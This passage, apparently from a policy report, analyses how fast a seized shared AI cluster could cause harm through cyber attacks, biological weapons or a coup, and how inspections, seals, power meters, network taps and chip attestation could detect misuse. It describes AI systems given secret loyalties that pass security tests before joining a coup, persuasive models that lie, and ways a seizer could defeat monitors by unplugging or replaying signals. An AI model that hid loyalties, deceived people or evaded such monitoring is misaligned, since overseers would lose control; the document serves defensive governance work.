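| Training a new frontier model | About three months on a frontier cluster; two years or more on 100,000 H100s | The research needed before the main run | 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium, or longer than any conversion time |

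## How long a running model needs to do serious harm

A dangerous model running under the seizer's control may still need time to do serious harm, much as a state with enough weapon-grade uranium may still be months away from a bomb. The time to harm runs from when the model starts running under the seizer's control until it has caused serious harm or shifted power irreversibly. The other owners can respond during this time as well as during the breakout time. The time to harm depends mainly on how much of the remaining work happens on computers. A cyber attack happens almost entirely on computers, while a biological weapon requires a laboratory and a coup requires people who will obey.

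### Cyber attack

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has models attack simulated computer networks known as cyber ranges. In a range called "The Last Ones", the attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

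AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a range focused on computers that control industrial machinery. The April version had failed at that range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its skill with the machinery was never properly tested.

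These ranges were easier than many real targets. The networks were small, with no defenders and little defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also started with network access, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The 20 hours are a human's working time, so the owners of a seized cluster could not use them to determine how long a model would take.

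AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no route planted by AISI for the models to find. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

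In the Zero Energy results, the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to its fastest run.

Zero Energy still lacked much of what protects a real organisation. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to detect and respond to intruders. AISI turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. That makes the test less representative of what an ordinary user could do with these models, but someone who controlled the cluster and its weights could disable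 them too.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

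Control of one company's network would rarely count as serious harm. Whoever seized the cluster would have to disable something many people depend on, such as a power grid, or attack a large number of organisations. Attacking many organisations need not take much longer than attacking one, because copies of the model can work in parallel. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier cluster.

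A cyber attack on weakly defended targets therefore probably adds one or two days to the breakout time. It could add only hours if whoever seized the cluster had already found a way in, perhaps through covert misuse of the same cluster. An attack on organisations with alert security teams might add weeks, but this is a guess, because AISI's published tests included no such teams.

Newer models will probably shorten these times. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on the same range. AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend. They succeeded at almost all of the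 longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

Organisations that a seized model might attack can lengthen the time it would need to do serious harm by preparing before any seizure. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", monitor their systems continuously and be able to isolate and restore any that an attacker has compromised. If hospitals, banks and power companies followed this advice, a seized model would have fewer easy targets.

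### Biological weapons

To make a biological weapon, people have to grow and handle living material, which a computer cannot do for them. AI could still help by explaining the work and solving problems as they arise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such help was to beginners. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and made cells glow green.

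Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. All worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

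Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

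The participants' records suggest that the benefit was small because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not always recognise the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a video than from text.

The trial's results do not rule out a substantial effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

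The trial is still useful for estimating time. After eight weeks with a fully equipped laboratory, more than nine in ten participants had not completed the core tasks, even though they did not have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the stages into one project. A faction with no trained biologists would have to do all of this, and would probably need many months even if a better model prevented most of its mistakes.

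A host government, by contrast, can order experienced scientists to do the work in existing laboratories. Hong and colleagues did not study experts, so their trial gives no figure for this case. But better advice does not make cells grow faster, and a failed experiment has to be repeated from the start. The scientists would also have to produce enough of the agent, test it and find a way to release it. Biological weapons therefore probably add at least several weeks for a prepared state, and months or longer for anyone who has to learn the work.

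The other owners can use those weeks only if they know where the laboratory is. Shutting down the cluster would stop the scientists from getting more advice, but they would keep any designs and instructions the model had already given them. The other owners therefore gain most by acting early, while the work still depends on the model.

### A grab for political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Until now, coups have needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, so a plotter with few supporters usually fails or never tries. AI that could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs would remove that protection.

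A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Developers could also give such systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. A few people with exclusive access to the best models might use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers, building up power until nobody could stop them.

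Software could speed up much of the preparation. Thousands of copies of a model could look for flaws in military networks, search intercepted messages for opponents and potential allies, and write plans, orders and propaganda. A cluster could perhaps do this work in days, while a faction's human staff might need months.

But the argument also depends on things that a cluster cannot supply quickly. Somebody has to build the military robots, and an army has to buy, test and deploy them. A country that relies on human soldiers on the day of the seizure will still rely on them a week later. Judges, civil servants and local governments can also resist or delay, and the faction would have to defeat them or win them over. However, Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, so a faction would not need to automate a whole army.

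The time could be much shorter if the host state's army or ministries already depended on models running on the seized cluster. The faction could then replace those models with altered versions without having to persuade anyone to adopt new systems. This might take only the hours or days needed for fine-tuning. The co-owners should therefore ask which government services use the cluster, as well as what its models can do.

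Persuasion is the part of a political takeover with the best experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

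The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for human persuaders, depending on the group.

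The advantage apparently came from how much the models could write. They averaged 294 words a message, against 54 for the debaters, and made many factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so someone who seized a cluster might lose little persuasive power by having the model lie.

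AI also influenced how much people gave to charity. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s might hold about 150,000 of these conversations at once, on the assumptions used earlier for a model the size of LongCat-2.0. If each lasted 14 minutes, the median in the opinion studies, the cluster could complete about 15 million a day and talk to 50 million adults in a little over three days.

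Finding 50 million people willing to talk would be far harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and warn that sustained conversations are hard to reproduce outside an experiment. Messaging services can block accounts, and news of the seizure might make people suspicious. Changing someone's view of a policy is also much easier than persuading a general to support a coup, and the experiments did not test anything like that.

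The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the change in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. For human persuaders it had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations. Such a campaign would therefore be most useful to a faction just before an election or referendum, when a change of a few points for a few days might be enough to affect the result.

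A faction that already commanded enough troops could attempt a coup within days, as others did before AI existed, and using the cluster might not slow it down. A faction that needed AI to make up for a lack of supporters would probably take months, because it would have to deploy the systems and overcome resistance. The co-owners can estimate this time only by looking at who controls the host state's forces and how much the state's institutions depend on the cluster.

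### Lasting advantages and irreversible steps

To gain a lasting advantage over other countries, whoever seized the cluster would have to turn the model's abilities into weapons, money or political control, which takes factories, customers and allies as well as computing. A single successful cyber attack or persuasion campaign would not be enough. Aarne and Petrie doubted that a state could win a decisive advantage within hours of breaking an AI agreement. On this view, the other owners have months to respond, even if the model is running on the first day.

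The seizer's lead might not last through those months. In July 2026, AISI found that a leading model whose weights anyone could download was four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Unless the seizer kept improving the stolen model, other governments would have a similarly capable model within about six months, and could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

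But the seizer can do irreversible things long before it has a lasting advantage. Once it has copied the weights to another site, the other owners cannot recall them or be sure that they have found every copy. They also cannot undo a completed attack. An organisation with good backups may restore its computers in days, but it cannot make stolen information secret again, and nobody can recall a contagious disease after its release.

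The objection and the reply concern different deadlines. The co-owners may have to act within an hour to stop the seizer from copying the weights, and within a day or two to prevent a first cyber attack. They may have months to prevent a permanent shift in power. Even if they miss the early deadlines, they could still have good reason to act, because a model running on a few dozen chips elsewhere can do much less than thousands of copies on the original cluster.

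In June 2025, more than a week passed between Israel's first strikes on Iran and the American strike on Fordow. If the co-owners took that long to cut a seized cluster's power, they would probably be too late to prevent the first cyber attacks. They could still interrupt a biological weapons project or a slow political takeover that depended on the cluster, unless the seizer had moved the model elsewhere.

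## What inspection is worth when the time is short

Inspections can shorten the time it takes to notice a violation, but not the response time. Their value therefore depends on the response window, which is the breakout time minus the response time. An inspection within that window can help stop the violator, but a later one can only establish what happened.

### Fixed dates and random dates

Suppose inspectors visit every T days, always notice a violation when they come, and must detect it within w days of its start, where w < T. If the violation starts at a random moment, the probability that the next visit comes in time is w/T. But a violator who knows the schedule would start just after a visit, so the inspectors would always return too late. A fixed schedule catches every violation in time only if w is longer than T.

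Random visits remove that safe moment. If visits occur independently at an average rate of m a day, the chance of at least one during a window of w days is 1 − e^(−mw), whatever day the violator chooses. The table assumes an average of one visit every 30 days.

| Response window | Fixed dates, violation starts at random | Fixed dates, violation starts just after a visit | Random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
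| 90 days | Certain | Certain | 95 percent |
| 7 days | 23 percent | 0 | 21 percent |
| 1 day | 3 percent | 0 | 3 percent |

Monthly visits are ample for a 90-day window but nearly useless for a one-day window. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation in time, inspectors visiting at random would need to come about every 39 days for the 90-day window, every three days for the seven-day window, and more than twice a day for the one-day window.

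A limit on the number of visits weakens the case for random dates. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a game theory paper, considers an operator who can count the visits. If an agreement allows twelve a year and the twelfth takes place in October, the operator knows that nobody will come before January. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) calculate the expected delay before detection with one surprise visit a year and a check at the year's end. If the operator has to choose in advance when to start a violation, the best random timing reduces the delay to 4.4 months. If the operator can wait until after the visit, the delay is six months, the same as with an announced visit in the middle of the year.

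Remote surveillance avoids this problem. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time* that an operator can see inspectors arrive but cannot observe a check made through remote instruments, and so cannot wait until it is over.

Inspectors also miss things. Avenhaus and Krieger's earlier study describes a store for spent nuclear fuel at Lingen in Germany, where inspectors check the seals on the casks every three months. A one-day visit may leave them two to three hours inside the store, enough to check 24 to 36 seals at five minutes each. If the store held its full 125 loaded casks, a random sample of that size would have a 19 to 29 percent chance of including a single broken seal. If each visit had a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation, three monthly visits in a 90-day window would catch 49 percent of violations instead of all of them. For a 7-day window starting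 at a random time, the chance of detection would fall from 23 percent to less than 5 percent.

The right inspection frequency also changes when a plant speeds up. In December 2024, Iran altered its Fordow plant to raise production of 60 percent enriched uranium from 4.7 kg to more than 34 kg a month, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA says Iran agrees more monitoring Fordo enrichment plant* (2024). This cut the time Fordow needed to add one significant quantity to Iran's stock from about nine months to about five weeks. The IAEA asked for more frequent and more intensive inspections, and Iran agreed. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran agrees to increased IAEA inspections*, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said more inspections were natural after an increase in capacity. The owners of an AI cluster would have the same reason to revise their inspection schedule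 whenever they added chips.

### When the response takes longer than the breakout

No inspection schedule can stop a violator if the response takes longer than the breakout. Even inspectors who are always on site can only reduce the delay before detection to zero, and the response would still come too late.

When the window for detection is short but positive, a faster response can help as much as more frequent visits. If breakout takes ten days and the response takes eight, inspectors have two days to detect a violation. Monthly visits on fixed dates would have about a 7 percent chance of catching a randomly timed violation soon enough. The owners could raise this to 20 percent by visiting every ten days or by cutting the response time to four days. The faster response would also help against an open seizure, which the owners would notice without inspectors.

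Computer security specialists make a similar comparison. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) models defence in terms of protection time, detection time and reaction time. A lock that holds for six hours is enough only if its owner can discover the break-in and send someone within that time.

Avenhaus and Krieger discuss the same difficulty in nuclear safeguards. In one of their models, inspectors win if they detect a violation within a critical time, an idea based on the IAEA's conversion times. They write that the model is weak because a serious international reaction may take weeks or months, far longer than the conversion time. They therefore spend most of the study on models in which inspectors try to detect the violation as early as possible.

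Early detection may still deter a violator who fears the consequences. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a party that expects to gain less by violating the agreement than by complying. Suppose a violator gains something if nobody stops it in time and otherwise suffers a loss. With random monthly visits, the loss has to be nearly four times the gain to deter if the window is 7 days, and about 30 times the gain if the window is one day. With no window, only a penalty that still hurts the violator after it has succeeded can deter.

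### Gan's model of a monitored pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds the cost of monitoring to this calculation. His model concerns two rival countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. One country is the leader, and the follower is six months behind. Either may secretly resume. Gan gives each country the same illustrative values for the four possible outcomes:

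| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances while its rival stays paused | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values combine assumptions about survival, control over the future, development costs and the risk of catastrophe. Survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4. If both countries pause, they share control equally, so each gets 2 for it. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2 for pausing, each country's total is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing whether the other races or pauses, so both race and get 1.0 each.

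Monitoring produces findings, which in the model are always true and public. If a country cheats, findings arrive at random at a rate of m a month, so the chance of one within a window of w months is again 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat therefore gets 1.0 if a finding comes in time and 3.2 if it does not. On average, cheating is worth

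3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Monitoring deters cheating if this is no more than 2.5, the value of complying. Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The number ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so to deter cheating, inspectors must be able to detect it at a rate of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A country that cheated would then face only a 32 percent chance of discovery in time. This is enough to deter it because discovery would leave it 1.5 worse off than complying, while success would leave it only 0.7 better off. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success, and reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

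Each country must also prefer the monitored agreement to a race. In the example, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, before subtracting the burden of monitoring, which is 27 × m. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Monitoring can be strong enough to deter and still acceptable to both countries only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months when calculated from unrounded figures. Gan calls this the critical window.

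### Why the window shrinks during the pause

Gan's example assumes that the leader can restart at once, so the window equals the time the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen frontier in secret. At the start, this catch-up takes 12 months even though the follower is only six months behind. About 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but these run out as the gap closes, and the follower has to finish through its own research.

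In Gan's model, the follower needs only 5.74 months to catch up after a 24-month pause. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so the follower ends up with 16 times as much. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing capacity, so the follower's own research becomes four times as fast. Ideas spread no faster than before, so catch-up time roughly halves instead of falling to a quarter.

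Gan's simpler formula, which holds research speed constant during the catch-up, gives a similar result:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and u is the starting ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own. If a follower that starts six months behind catches up in 12 months, u is about 3.9. If the follower's own research becomes four times as fast, u falls to just under 1 and the catch-up time falls to about 5.1 months.

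After 18.9 months of pause, the window falls below the critical 6.89 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. A fixed inspection standard would also go out of date. If the follower cheated in month 12, inspectors who found out ten months later would meet a one-year standard, but the follower would have caught up after 8.61 months.

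The estimate that the agreement could last until month 18.9 depends heavily on Gan's inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. With a two-month delay in restarting, it could last only until month 10.9. Even at the original monitoring cost, the agreement could not begin if the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader, because the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window.

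### A seven-day window in the same formula

For a seven-day window, or 0.23 months, the formula requires about 1.7 findings a month, and for a one-day window nearly 12. The seven-day figure is 52 times the figure for a 12-month window and 30 times the most that either country would pay for. Monitoring would have to become at least 30 times cheaper before two such countries would agree to a pause with a seven-day window.

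This result's inverse relation between monitoring and time also applies to a shared cluster. If the window is half as long, inspectors must find violations at twice the rate to deter them equally well. This holds for any value of ξ, as long as findings arrive at random and the cheat is worse off once the other side responds.

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and they affect the result a great deal, so the figure of 1.7 should not be read as an estimate for a real cluster. If a successful breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, ξ would rise to about 1.8 and the critical window to 32 months. When Gan replaced his assumed risks with those from his own simulation, in which a race ended in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, restarting after a discovery was at first too dangerous to be a credible threat, and cooperation was possible only between months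 6.1 and 10.4.

The model also assumes that each side can restart its own programme, which a cluster's minority owners may be unable to do. It does not describe an open seizure, but it is more useful for covert misuse, where the host could gain by hiding its actions and the owners could still suspend its access if they found out early.

### What inspectors can still establish

Covert misuse can last long enough for ordinary inspections to catch it. Suppose the host used 5 percent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s for a GPT-4-sized training run and recorded the work as something else. By the formula used earlier, the run would take about four months. If the other owners needed a month to stop it, they would have about 90 days to detect it, and monthly inspections could work well.

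A forbidden fine-tuning run might take only 14 hours on 1,000 chips. Monthly inspectors would almost never arrive during it, but they could find it afterwards in the cluster's records. That would be too late to stop somebody from copying the model. The discovery could still expose a host that was preparing for a seizure, provided the host could not alter the records.

Inspection is also most likely to succeed at a site like a shared cluster. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems used for nuclear arms control. The most notable failures of earlier systems involved secret facilities. Such facilities would matter to the owners of a shared cluster only if the host had sent the model weights to one.

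The owners can count the chips to work out how fast a seizer could train a model. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests an AI version of the itemised lists of nuclear material that plants send to the IAEA. Data centres would list their chips, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea as hardly feasible at present because no international body can demand such lists. This obstacle matters less for a shared cluster, since the owners could require the lists in their founding agreement.

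Inspectors can also check what is stored on the site, which largely determines breakout time. They could confirm which finished models the cluster holds, whether the weights are encrypted and who has the keys, but they cannot prove that nobody has made another copy. Their knowledge also goes out of date once they lose access. The IAEA warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared uranium, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurance about it. An inventory of models would go out of date faster, because a cluster could finish a new one within weeks of the last visit.

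Finally, inspectors can check before any crisis that the devices for disabling the cluster are working. The length of the response window does not limit this use, because the checks happen before anyone seizes the cluster. Baker expects that inspectors would need to confirm that mechanisms built into AI chips are present and intact. By his rough calculations, inspecting data centres for this purpose would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less.

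Inspectors have to test more machines if a small amount of tampering would matter. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 standard machines. If the host had tampered with 1 percent of them, testing 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But four machines are enough to run one copy of a model the size of LongCat-2.0. If the host had altered only four, inspectors would have to test more than half the cluster to have the same chance of finding at least one. Sampling can therefore show that most of a seized cluster would stop, but it cannot rule out that a few copies of the model would keep running.

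### Visitors, residents and partner staff

Frequent visits can come close to a permanent presence. The 2015 Iran deal gave IAEA inspectors daily access on request to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow (IAEA, 2025). In 2020 the agency made 426 inspections across Iran, an average of more than one a day, according to The Iran Primer's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*. An Iranian law restricted the agency's access from February 2021.

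Inspectors living at the site would leave the operator no safe period between visits and could follow up a suspicion the same day. If each daily check had a 20 percent chance of revealing a violation, a week of checks would reveal it 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for monthly visits. If inspectors had only one day, the chance would be 20 percent. They would therefore need access to job records and network traffic, since they cannot tell which model the machines are running by walking past them.

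Resident inspectors would add little once a seizure had begun, because the host could confine or expel them. They would help most beforehand, if they noticed the host bringing in new administrators, copying keys or installing extra generators.

Partner staff who help run the cluster could learn more than inspectors, because they would see what it was doing in the course of their jobs. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, made this case for nuclear plants in 2005, saying that a multinational staff puts every participant under closer scrutiny from its partners (Scoop, *UN Panel Says Multilateral Approach Needed To Keep Nuclear Arms From Terrorists*). He chaired the expert group that wrote the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005).

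Partner staff could also lengthen the breakout time, which inspectors cannot do. If partner staff ran the software that restarts failed machines, or held some of the administrators' accounts, anyone who seized the cluster would have to replace them, persuade them or force them to help. But partner staff who only attended meetings and read reports would be little more than resident inspectors.

This arrangement would give more people access to the weights and the owners' technical secrets, which increases the risk of theft, and a host worried about espionage might refuse to give foreigners important jobs. The host could also train its own people to take over, so the owners would need to check regularly whether the cluster could run without their staff, for instance by reviewing who had carried out recent restarts and repairs.

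## What alarms can do, and how long a decision takes

Instruments installed at a site can detect a violation within minutes, whereas an inspector who visits once a month may miss it altogether. But an alarm doesn't stop a violation by itself, so its value depends on how quickly the other owners act on it, and they may lose far more time deciding what to do than the alarm saved.

### From signal to action

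An alarm leads to action in five steps. An instrument or a person signals that something has changed. Somebody confirms that the signal is genuine, then establishes who is responsible, which security specialists call attribution. The owners decide what to do, and somebody carries out the decision. The last four steps make up the response time.

An open seizure shortens the early steps. If the host turns the other owners' staff away at the gate, that confirms the alarm. The owners can also cut the cluster's power before they know who is responsible, because losing control of it is enough justification. Sanctions or a military strike, however, require a named culprit, so a host government could delay them by claiming that a rebel faction held the site.

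Covert misuse is much harder to confirm, and most proposed AI instruments are meant to detect it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding covert violations would not prevent open ones. For open violations, their agreement relies on enforcement and on keeping the technology from spreading.

### Seals, cameras and enrichment monitors

The IAEA closes containers and equipment with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. It also installs cameras in places such as spent fuel stores. Traditionally, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), inspectors return regularly to check the seals and collect the recordings. This gives them evidence of what happened but no alarm. The instruments can raise an alarm only if they transmit their data and somebody is watching.

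An online enrichment monitor measures a plant's output directly, by sitting on a pipe and detecting gamma rays from the uranium-235 in the gas inside. It combines this reading with the gas's pressure and temperature to calculate the enrichment level, so no one has to wait for a laboratory to analyse a sample. The monitor would quickly reveal that a plant had begun making weapon-grade uranium, provided the gas still flowed through the monitored pipe.

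The IAEA uses these instruments routinely. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission. Expanding remote monitoring is one of its published priorities.

Inspectors may still need to visit to find out what set off an alarm. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, a procedure called complementary access lets them enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. The IAEA used it 183 times in 2018. A day is much less than the week or more a state needs to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts, but a seized cluster could start running a model within minutes.

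### Instruments for an AI cluster

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal violations by itself. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, network taps that record data passing between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

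The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Llama 3 had 529 listed contributors and Google's first Gemini model had 1,254, so many people would have the chance to report a large secret project. But a faction might need only a few loyal administrators, and automation could reduce the number of people who know what a cluster is doing.

Power meters are simple, and the owners could fit one to each rack of servers. A sudden change in consumption might show that a cluster had switched from answering users to training a model. Smaller jobs are harder to detect. On the earlier figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 170 megawatts. A fine-tuning run on 1,000 chips would account for 1 percent of that, and one copy of a model the size of LongCat-2.0 for about 0.03 percent. A site-wide meter with a 2 percent error would miss both.

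Network taps could reveal more by recording a random sample of the traffic, which analysts would compare with the jobs the operator had declared. They work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owners hold the key. The most thorough version would tap the links between individual chips, and manufacturers would need to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

The most detailed information would come from the chips themselves. A chip could issue a digitally signed report of which model it had run and on what data, and outsiders could check the signature. Developers have released a limited version of this as open-source software. The weak point is the hardware that holds the signing keys. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technologies.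 Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

| Nuclear instrument | AI counterpart | Readiness of the AI counterpart | After an open seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Tamper sensors and server cases that show signs of opening | Strong versions for AI servers still need development | They report tampering or go silent |
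| Cameras | Cameras in the machine halls | Standard in data centres, but the owners would need recordings that the host cannot alter | The seizer can disconnect them |
| Online enrichment monitors | Power meters and network taps | Basic meters exist; analysis methods and the most thorough taps do not | The seizer can disconnect them |
| Operators' accounting reports | Signed reports from chips | Limited versions exist; the chips' security is doubtful | They stop, or become unreliable if the seizer obtains the signing keys |
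| Satellite images and intelligence | The same | In use | They continue, but may not show which model is running |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated how well states could verify different kinds of agreement. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal, which is encouraging for a shared cluster. They also judged that states could not yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but could after five years of serious effort. They rated an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies "no" today and "maybe" after the same five years.

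Progress since then seems limited. In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) still described what new verification tools could make possible. Owners founding a cluster now could install meters, cameras and basic tamper sensors, but would be unwise to rely on signed reports from chips in the host's possession.

### When a signal stops

Signals that do not need the host's cooperation are the most likely to survive a seizure. Satellites can photograph the site, and infrared images may show whether it is still giving off heat. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and talk to people inside. The IAEA collects news, trade announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities in a database that it refreshes twice a day. Krawec proposes an AI version, which independent researchers could build without permission from any state or developer.

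The owners could learn from these sources that the cluster was running, but probably not what it was running, because a harmless model and a dangerous one of the same size give off the same heat. Harack and colleagues note that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computing from outside.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar loss when a state removes their equipment, because they lose "continuity of knowledge", their term for an unbroken record of seals, recordings and measurements. According to Georgia Tech, North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and restarted work on uranium and plutonium within a few years. Outsiders now rely on satellite images, radioactive particles in the air and seismic data, which can reveal a bomb test but show much less of the work leading up to one.

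The owners of a cluster have to treat the loss of a signal as an alarm. Otherwise, anyone who seized the cluster could defeat every instrument on the site by unplugging its cable. Each device could send a short signed message every few minutes, and a missing message would raise the alarm. Each message would need to include a new random number from the owners, so that the host could not record an hour of normal messages and play them back.

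Nuclear practice supports this rule, since the IAEA already counts refused access as a possible sign of diversion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation. The owners would then have grounds to act without proving what the host was doing inside.

But monitoring can stop without any wrongdoing by the monitored party. Cables fail, and a third party can destroy the equipment or drive the inspectors out. The IAEA's chief told his Board in September 2025 that the attacks on Iran had made a suspension of inspections inevitable, so the interruption there did not begin with an Iranian decision.

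Using several independent connections would make accidental losses of contact rarer. If a single connection is down 0.1 percent of the time, the owners lose contact for almost nine hours a year. With three connections that fail independently, all three would be down at once for a small fraction of a second a year. Real connections are less independent, since one power failure or earthquake could cut them all. The owners would also need at least one route, such as a satellite link, that does not pass through equipment run by the host.

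### A false alarm every four days

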